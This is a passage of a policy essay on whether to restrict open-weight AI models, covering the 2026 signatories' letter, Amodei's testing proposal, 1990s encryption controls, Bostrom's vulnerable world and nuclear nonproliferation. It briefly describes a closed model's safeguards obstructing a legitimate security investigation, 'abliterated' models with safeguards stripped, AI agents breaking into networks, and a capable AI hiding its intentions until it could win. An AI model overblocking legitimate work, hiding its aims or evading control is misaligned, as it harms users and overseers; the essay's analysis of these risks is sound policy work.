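Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Google and OpenAI were more surprising signatories, since both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious a day before the letter came out, telling journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but not directly opposing a ban. CrowdStrike was among the first to sign, three months before it reported on Vapor Panda's use of a DeepSeek model.

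The signatories' best point concerns defenders. In the clearest example, closed models' safeguards obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to show a model large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files, and with GLM-5.2 it did in hours what would usually take days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

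The Next Web noted that Anthropic, which refused to sign, had used much the same reasoning in June. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models, the company objected that other models offered the same capability, so the order would mainly take that capability away from people who obey the rules.

Amodei accepts much of the letter but disputes its claim about defence. Writing on Anthropic's website, he says broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where making a countermeasure takes far longer than making a pathogen. He wants this tested before each release. Approved access to a less restricted closed model might also have been enough for Hugging Face, but its investigators needed help immediately, and approval could have taken days.

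Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial reply from the history of software. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. For years they have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because companies can examine their own software more closely than outsiders can. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, since fifteen-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The precedent also covers only part of the problem, because a fuzzer can find a flaw but can't break into a company and move through its network the way agents using ARTEX did in 2026.

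The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI, including their claim that advanced systems will spread slowly through the economy. That claim matters less for misuse than for loss of control, because a criminal can adopt a new tool without the delays that slow a large company. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open releases to increase competition and resilience, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They regard such an AI as speculative, but someone who expects it within a few years will reasonably consider openness much riskier than they do.

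A more practical weakness is that resilience needs competent government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local authorities have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and they think this is one reason officials find it easier to restrict a few AI companies. They respond that governments should improve, because the damage will be greater if prevention fails and nobody has prepared. That is good advice, but a fair comparison would be between the resilience a government will probably achieve and the controls it will probably impose.

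Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also allows some controls. They call American restrictions on chip exports "a modest intervention" and consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild. The mandatory test that Amodei wants is harder to reconcile with their argument, because a test that lets a government forbid publication amounts to the licensing they fear.

### US encryption controls in the 1990s

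Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on encryption as an example of controls that governments were right to drop. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the US government treated nearly all encryption products as munitions. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, had to name the customer, and could wait weeks or months for approval. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on these decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government generally allowed exports of commercial products with keys of 40 bits (ones and zeros).

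Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or about 5,500 years. An exportable product could therefore give much weaker protection than a restricted one.

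Congress never restricted the use of encryption within the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want the expense of producing two versions. Many Americans therefore got the weaker version.

Strong encryption still spread abroad. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email security program with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government didn't challenge it. Foreign programmers could also add encryption to open-source software that had left the United States without it. By the end of the decade, an industry-sponsored study had counted 805 competing products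 from 35 countries.

The government tried to keep some control by other means. In 1993 it proposed a standard known as Clipper, which had stronger encryption but gave the authorities a way in. Few people adopted it. In 1996 it offered to relax the rules for companies that promised to develop systems with recoverable keys, but it dropped that condition two years later. An expert panel Congress had requested concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes growing pressure on Congress from industry and privacy groups. In September 1999, with a bill to loosen the controls moving through the House of Representatives, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would relax them itself. New rules in January 2000 largely removed the limits on key length.

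By then, online commerce needed strong encryption, European governments were dropping their own restrictions, and the US military wanted to buy secure commercial software. The US government also risked losing in court, where some judges had ruled that encryption source code was protected speech.

The harm officials predicted is hard to measure. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they were critics of the controls who worked for a computer company, and they were writing only five years after the change. Since then, criminals have used strong encryption to lock victims' files for ransom, and police often complain that they can't read suspects' messages. But the same technology protects bank transfers, online shopping and private conversations for billions of people, and the United States has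 not brought back the old controls.

The case also partly supports prevention, because Diffie and Landau think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, the main customers were governments and only a few companies made the equipment. The controls failed once many businesses wanted the technology and anyone could copy it.

In the 1990s, foreigners working for American companies needed an export licence to work on encryption, even inside the United States. The Clinton administration ended that requirement in 1999, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic imposed a similar one on the company's foreign employees.

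Encryption mainly protects its users, so the world became more secure as more people adopted it, and the main loss was to police and intelligence agencies. But an AI model that can break into networks or help design a pathogen can be used to harm people directly. The good outcome with encryption is therefore weak evidence that publishing such a model will also turn out well.

The other difference between AI and encryption favours control. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and the program fitted in a book. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, which gives governments a chokepoint before publication that they lacked with encryption. Once a developer has published the weights, the two cases are more alike, though the largest models still need expensive machines to run.

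### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander gives a different reason not to demand controls now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he describes himself as neutral about open-weight models. He doubts they can last in their present form, because they will become too dangerous, but he values them because people who own an AI outright don't need a company's permission to use it. He thinks this could matter a great deal if AI becomes central to the economy.

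He argues that people resist making sacrifices to prevent a future danger, then demand drastic action once it has hurt someone. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. Because campaigners have limited influence, he thinks they should push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. This applies to AI takeover, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think it applies to hacking, because he expects criminals to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which governments would panic and ban open weights.

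He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most attempts have killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would lead to a ban. The companies defending open weights are strong and sure they are right, so he thinks campaigners who fought them now would lose and have no goodwill left for campaigning on AI takeover. He recommends that they publish an honest prediction and wait, though they could still support good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as they admitted that effect.

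A ban imposed after the first disaster could not recall the weights the attackers had used, but it could stop later releases, which would hold open-weight models near the level they had already reached. That might be tolerable if the disaster came early, but if it came late, much more dangerous models would already be in circulation. The level wouldn't stay fixed even under a ban, because people could keep training the published weights, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3.

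The warning might also never come. Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings, which is three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If attempts happen at random at an average of r per year, the chance of none in T years is

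e^(−rT).

If there is one attempt every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in three years is 22%. If effectiveness doubled every month, the interval would shrink from three years to nine months, and the chance of no attempt would rise to 69%. These rates are only illustrations, but the calculation favours Alexander's view because it counts every attempt as a warning. An attempt would be a warning only if the authorities recognised the attack and learned that AI had helped. The authorities in Tokyo took years to discover that anyone had released anthrax there in 1993.

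Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year, the chance of going three years without a warning falls to about 0.2%, though the chance of going nine months without one is still 22%. He also thinks hacking alone will alarm governments enough to act. A ban prompted by hacking would also limit biological misuse.

The evidence for that is mixed so far. The Hugging Face break-in did not lead Washington to restrict open weights. Within weeks, hundreds of companies had signed a letter opposing a ban, and the administration had reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its testing framework. But the break-in is a weak test of his prediction, because the agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, which mainly develops closed models. The attacks with DeepSeek models that autumn were closer to what he predicted, but they led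 to an FBI warning and security advice rather than a ban.

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau report that neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea. The government reacted forcefully to the attacks in other ways, so Alexander is right that disasters produce action. But by 2001 online commerce depended on encryption, and nobody had shown that the attackers depended on it. If hospitals and manufacturers come to rely on open-weight models in the same way, a ban will be harder to pass each year, even after a disaster. Campaigners who save their influence by waiting may then need much more of it.

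Governments can also act sooner than Alexander expects. China's ministries published their draft export controls the day before Vapor Panda's campaign began, and three large Chinese developers limited their releases within about a month.

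## What is the case for continuing to insist on prevention?

People who insist on prevention think that a control can prevent some attacks even if it often fails, and that a few dangers are too large for any society to plan around. Some also expect governments to later accept controls that they reject today.

### What a leaky control can achieve

Would-be attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so an obstacle that an expert gets around in a day may stop most novices. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a dangerous model for a serious attack, and a control makes the model harder to obtain. The numbers in this table are invented.

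| Attackers | Chance that each succeeds with the model | Share the control stops | Expected successes without the control | Expected successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 novices | 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 90 skilled people | 5% | 50% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 experts | 30% | None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 16.5 | 6.2 |

The control prevents more than 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though it has no effect on the experts. It would be especially useful if AI mainly helps novices, because experts could have done much of the work without AI.

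Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they argue that inspections and penalties raise the cost of smuggling chips. They also credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction rare, but they don't measure either effect. Drug policy offers better evidence that a leaky control can still do a lot of good for a while. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied what happened after the US government shut down two major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in 1995. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. Prices returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

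Controls on drug-making chemicals are a poor comparison once a model is public. A drug maker needs fresh chemicals for every batch, whereas one expert can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for everyone. Novices then need no special skill, and the share of them that the safeguards stop drops from 90% to almost nothing. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models.

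Supporters of prevention can reply that each attacker has to get past some controls separately. Each person who wants dangerous DNA has to get an order past a supplier, and each person who wants a large cluster of chips has to find someone willing to rent it. Delaying publication also works, because an expert can't share weights that nobody outside the developer has. This argument supports those measures, but it gives little support to safeguards inside a model that anyone can download.

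### When a single success is catastrophic

Cutting successful attacks by 60% is a clear improvement if the damage from each one is limited. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which such a cut might hardly help. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

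Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if someone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people with grievances destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

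Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

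He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such destruction and couldn't be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Removing half of them would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%, in his estimate. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by

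log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3

powers of ten. If the possible requirements are spread evenly over three powers of ten, halving the group prevents devastation in about a tenth of cases. If they are spread over six, it does so in about a twentieth. A leaky control is therefore least useful against the weapons that Bostrom fears most.

It also becomes hard to describe any baseline of risk as tolerable. A city can live with a steady rate of burglary because each burglary leaves the city standing. If the chance of a devastating attack is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is

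1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A society that accepted this yearly risk would probably suffer the attack within the lifetime of some children already born.

Bostrom's remedy is hard to accept. If an easy way to cause mass destruction became public, he thinks states would need to notice and stop anyone who started preparing to use it. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Every country would have to take part, because attackers could prepare in any country that refused. He therefore also thinks the world would need much stronger global governance.

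He doesn't recommend building this system. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never lose power. He presents the danger of a black ball as one reason for stronger surveillance and leaves the overall judgement open. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that his claim is this limited but denies that mass surveillance would be necessary even if one misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

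The best objection to using Bostrom's argument to support prevention is that permanent surveillance might be as bad as the disaster it was meant to stop. One reply is that this risk makes early control more attractive, because supervising a few companies before publication is far less intrusive than supervising everyone afterwards.

If training keeps getting cheaper, early control can only delay the problem. Bostrom still thinks a delay can help, and he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Toner would use the lag for the same purpose. She thinks society can keep adapting if this fails, while Bostrom allows that an adequate defence may never exist.

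There is no good evidence that any published AI model is a black ball. Biology is the most plausible place for one to appear because defences are slow, one success could be catastrophic and early attacks rarely give warning. Someone can therefore insist on preventing the release of highly capable biological models and still accept open-weight models in most other fields.

### Controls on chips, weights and AI services

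Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a more practical programme, modelled on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It consists of compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from people who should not have them. A seller would need a licence naming the recipient, and owners would have to report each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and officials would check that owners had destroyed the chips they discarded.

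Changes to the chips' built-in software could help the inspectors. For example, a chip could find its rough location by exchanging signals with landmarks at known positions. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the landmark. Several landmarks could place it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could then switch itself off if someone had smuggled it abroad. It could also stop working without regular authorisation, or connect only to chips in an approved group.

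All this assumes that a group's computing power limits what it can build. In support, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but it doesn't establish that a particular ability will always take the same amount. Toner replies that the amount keeps falling. Tracking chips also does little about a company that obtains them legally, trains a dangerous model and publishes it.

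Information security means protecting model weights and important research ideas from theft. Companies would limit how many employees can access the weights, vet those employees more thoroughly and get warnings from intelligence agencies about hackers' methods. They could also announce that they had deliberately put hidden weaknesses in their models, so that a thief couldn't safely rely on a stolen copy.

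Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim to stop terrorists and employees who want to release model weights for ideological reasons. They think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. It could take years, and by their account Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Excluding them would send many talented people abroad. They also think theft by a rival superpower is probably less dangerous than public release, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

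AI security covers the safeguards in AI services. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and check customers' identities. It can also install "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity indicates it is working on something like a weapon. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if its model helped someone cause a disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer liability to licensing because the best safeguards change every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

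They expect each safeguard to fail sometimes and rely on having several. If five independent safeguards each stopped half of all dangerous requests, only about 3% would get past all of them:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

The calculation fails for a model that anyone can download, because the same person then has the means to defeat every layer. Liability could still affect the developer, but only if a court knew which model the attacker had used and the developer had assets the court could reach.

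The programme therefore depends heavily on the ban on publishing dangerous weights, which needs the agreement of every country with a capable developer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that self-interest can be enough to secure that agreement. The United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on dangerous weapons while competing with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure its unguarded uranium and chemical weapons. China, too, has an interest in keeping expert virology from terrorists. They also concede that nonproliferation can't solve misuse permanently, but say it would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their position is therefore much closer to that of adaptation's supporters than the word "nonproliferation" suggests.

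### Can a rule work without much enforcement?

People obey many laws that nobody is likely to enforce against them. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, Rasmusen (2015) reviews two books on why, and doubts that fear of a penalty is the typical reason. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) looks at what lawmakers express by passing a law, apart from its direct control over behaviour. He thinks using law for expression makes most sense when lawmakers want to change a social norm, such as what people think is decent or shameful.

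A law against publishing models that can help design pathogens might work partly by giving people a common standard. Engineers might refuse to prepare such a release, investors might avoid the company behind it, and websites might decline to host the files. They could do all this without a law, but each might hesitate if they weren't sure that others would agree.

*Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (Patricia Funk, 2007) studies Swiss cantons that had made voting compulsory, with a fine of about a dollar for not voting. When they abolished the duty, turnout fell significantly, which suggests that the law had supported a habit that such a small fine can't explain. But voting is an easy duty that most citizens already approve of, while developers may have to give up money and reputation to keep a model closed.

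Weapons treaties are a closer comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Still, no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and the treaty may have strengthened that norm.

Ignored rules can also do harm. In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg put a fence across an entrance to a Dutch car park, leaving a gap. One sign told people to use another entrance, and a second forbade them to lock bicycles to the fence. When bicycles stood near the fence but were not locked to it, 27% of people went through the gap, compared with 82% when four bicycles were locked to it. Seeing that others had broken one rule apparently made people more willing to break another.

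People's loyalties also affect how they respond to a law. Nadler (2017) argues that attitudes to a law come from the interaction of the law, social influence and commitment to particular groups. In experiments published in 2005, she found that people who read about laws they considered unjust became more willing to say they would break unrelated ones. Many programmers are proud of sharing their work, and some responded to the encryption controls of the 1990s by finding ways around them. They might respond to a broad ban on open weights in the same way.

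Police can also enforce a widely ignored law against whomever they choose. New Yorkers jaywalked for decades, usually without consequences, but more than 90% of the people ticketed for it in 2023 were Black or Latino. The city legalised jaywalking the following year. If millions of people privately broke a ban on downloading powerful models, a government might prosecute only foreigners or its critics.

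These findings support a narrow rule for publishers over a broad one for users. Few companies can train a leading model, publication is easy to see, and officials can treat every company in their jurisdiction alike. Three Chinese developers showed restraint before their government's rules were final, which fits this view, although they could reasonably expect later enforcement. Sunstein also sensibly argues that lawmakers shouldn't pass a law for its message, however noble it seems, if its consequences are bad.

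### When governments' interests change

A proposal can also become possible years after it is first made. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the political will to control AI could change dramatically as the technology transforms the world. He is writing about slowing AI development to avoid loss of control, but the reasoning also applies to an agreement not to publish the most dangerous weights.

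People often assume that rival countries must race whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith shows that this doesn't follow if losing the race is bad but racing is also very dangerous. In his example, one country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligent AI first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.4, a shared world at 0.7 and extinction at 0. These values are added here for illustration. Its prospects are then

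- 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 if it alone rushes,
- 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if its rival alone rushes,
- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if neither does.

The country does best by holding back if its rival does too, but it will want to rush if it expects the rival to rush. Two such governments would both benefit from an agreement to hold back and would have little reason to break it. But this depends on what they value. If the country considered a world led by its rival worthless and a shared world worth only 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45, and it would rather rush alone. Carlsmith also warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway.

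China's draft controls of October 2026 came after Chinese models became much better at hacking, and they suggest that a government's view of its interests can change quickly. However, governments may change their minds only after someone has published the weights.

Bostrom thinks this is a reason to start early. Governments need time to understand why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions to enforce it, and opposition in one country can delay this for decades. The time between recognising a danger and needing protection from it could be much shorter. By his reasoning, campaigners who wait for the first disaster, as Alexander advises for most misuse, might win the political support they need but have no workable agreement ready.

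### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear nonproliferation took years to establish. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. Governments began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

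Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes the low number partly to treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading, and he notes that no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Exporting countries also restrict sales of equipment for making bomb material. These arrangements make a secret programme slower and riskier, and they give other governments a legal reason to object when they discover one. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

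The treaty explains at most part of the difference between Kennedy's 20 countries and today's nine. Kennedy was warning about what could happen, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb. Others relied on American protection, and the United States put direct pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. The treaty supported these efforts, but its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

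The system also failed in serious ways. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The regime survived these failures and improved because of some of them, which is the best historical support for continuing to insist on an imperfect control.

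But bomb material is much easier to control than model weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a weapon. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment, and a thief who steals enough for one bomb can make only one. When someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and may not notice. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take just over six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Everyone who receives the weights can pass them on, and running the model doesn't use them up.

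Advanced chips are a better chokepoint, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium. But businesses use millions of these chips for harmless purposes, while highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses.

Even the nuclear regime depends on enrichment staying difficult. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't be worth making bombs easier to produce. AI companies, by contrast, keep making training cheaper because they have strong commercial reasons to. The nuclear case therefore supports controlling chips and the release of new models, but it gives little reason to think weights can be controlled after publication.

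### Amodei's position and Anthropic's interests

Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026, published on Anthropic's website, is the best-known recent case for this kind of prevention. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category, and not only because openness has benefits. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so banning open weights wouldn't help. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Open-weight models may make these dangers worse, but he doesn't think that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would stop criminals.

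Amodei asks for three measures instead. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should act against smuggling and other ways of evading the restrictions. He expects this mainly to reduce the danger from authoritarian governments, though it would also make dangerous models harder to train beyond the reach of American law.

Governments should also deter industrial-scale distillation, because it allows Chinese developers to build better models than their chip supply would otherwise permit. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*, Anthropic had recently told a Senate committee that Alibaba carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on Claude.

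Finally, Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The rule would apply to models from any country but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests should establish whether an open-weight model is more dangerous than a closed one and whether its developer can reduce the danger. One approach he considers promising is training models in separable parts, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched. He doesn't say exactly what should happen to a model that fails.

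He accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Securing China's cooperation is the hardest part of his proposal because he also wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips, and China might demand relief from those restrictions in return. The United States and the Soviet Union managed a similar mixture of rivalry and cooperation over nuclear weapons, but it took them many years.

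Critics say that Amodei's position suits Anthropic's business, since cheap open-weight models compete with its closed ones. Mint reports accusations that Anthropic is using safety to disguise a desire for profit and control over AI's future. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the company as the only one defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. Critics also call distillation a standard part of AI development, and they find Anthropic's complaints about it awkward after the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

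Security researchers have also complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's models are too restrictive for defensive work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The article adds that the closed model which obstructed Hugging Face's investigation in July was probably Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, the signatories' best example of the need for open weights came from a failure of Anthropic's product.

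Amodei answers that he opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which he says would protect American AI companies from competition, and that such protection has never been his goal. This is a good reply to the claim that he wants to ban his competitors' products. It is less convincing about the measures he supports, since chip controls and action against distillation would weaken Chinese companies that offer cheaper models. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, but a rich company that already tests its models can afford them more easily than a new competitor. His exemption for less capable models would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

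A commercial motive doesn't make the proposals wrong. Nvidia and other signatories of the July letter also stood to gain from the policy they supported, and people with no stake in Anthropic's sales have made similar arguments about chips and testing. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have independent institutes run the tests and decide which models are capable enough to need them.

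## Does planning for prevention to fail make it fail?

A government that says it expects dangerous models to become public may make that outcome more likely. Voters could stop asking for controls, developers could treat the forecast as permission to publish, and ministers could pay for vaccines and backups by cutting the budget for inspectors. Any of these could happen without the others, and it would take different evidence to show each one.

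| What might happen | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The public stops supporting prevention | In an experiment, people who read about defences become less willing to support release tests than people who read about something else |
| Developers feel free to publish | Companies release riskier models after defences improve, and their internal documents give those defences, or other companies' expected releases, as a reason |
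| Money moves from prevention to adaptation | Budgets for testing and chip enforcement fall when spending on defence rises, and officials had no other reason to cut them |

Direct evidence about open-weight models is scarce. Climate policy and drug policy are the closest comparisons, because people in both fields have long worried that reducing the harm from a danger would weaken the effort to prevent it.

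### How adaptation to climate change became a taboo

In the 1980s, people who discussed climate policy treated adaptation as an important option. Over the next two decades, many campaigners for emission cuts came to see it as surrender. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) called this a taboo in *Climate change 2007* and quoted Al Gore, who in 1992 described adaptation as "a kind of laziness". Their co-author Daniel Sarewitz said in ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming* that people had portrayed adaptation as "selling out".

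The campaigners had a serious argument. Grist's *The adaptation trap and the nonskeptical delayers like Roger Pielke, part 1* disputed that adapting would be cheaper than fighting climate change, and that meaningful adaptation was possible unless countries began intense efforts to keep carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million. A supporter of prevention can argue similarly about AI. Defences that cope with the hacking models of 2026 may be useless against much more capable ones, so adaptation may work only if somebody also slows the spread of new capabilities.

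That argument is about how much adaptation can achieve. Psychologists and economists have tested a separate question, whether talking about adaptation weakens support for prevention.

### Experiments on public support

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Depending on the group, the article presented it as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect farms against drought. In one experiment, political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other groups did and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A repeat experiment didn't reproduce this result. The researchers found no evidence in either experiment that reading about adaptation lowered support for cutting emissions.

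*Exploring the adaptation-mitigation relationship* (2018) reports a survey in which people who had read about the possible costs of adapting to climate change were slightly more willing to support a gasoline tax than those who had read only that failure to cut emissions could be catastrophic. More specific information about costs had a larger effect. But learning that adaptation is expensive is different from learning that it works, and a minister who promises that the country will cope might reduce support for such a tax.

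Geoengineering is a harder test, because it sounds more like a substitute for cutting emissions. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested whether reading about such methods changes what people do as well as what they say. Of the 2,284 Americans in the final sample, one group read about cooling the planet with reflected sunlight, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. They could also click on links to climate petitions, and they said whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions.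 The text on reflected sunlight had no significant effect on any of these measures, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter. However, the donation measure involved very little money, since participants could earn at most 30 pence for correct answers.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people also found little effect in either direction, except when the message or the messenger was extreme. But Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, including a very optimistic one that suggested people wouldn't have to do much more.

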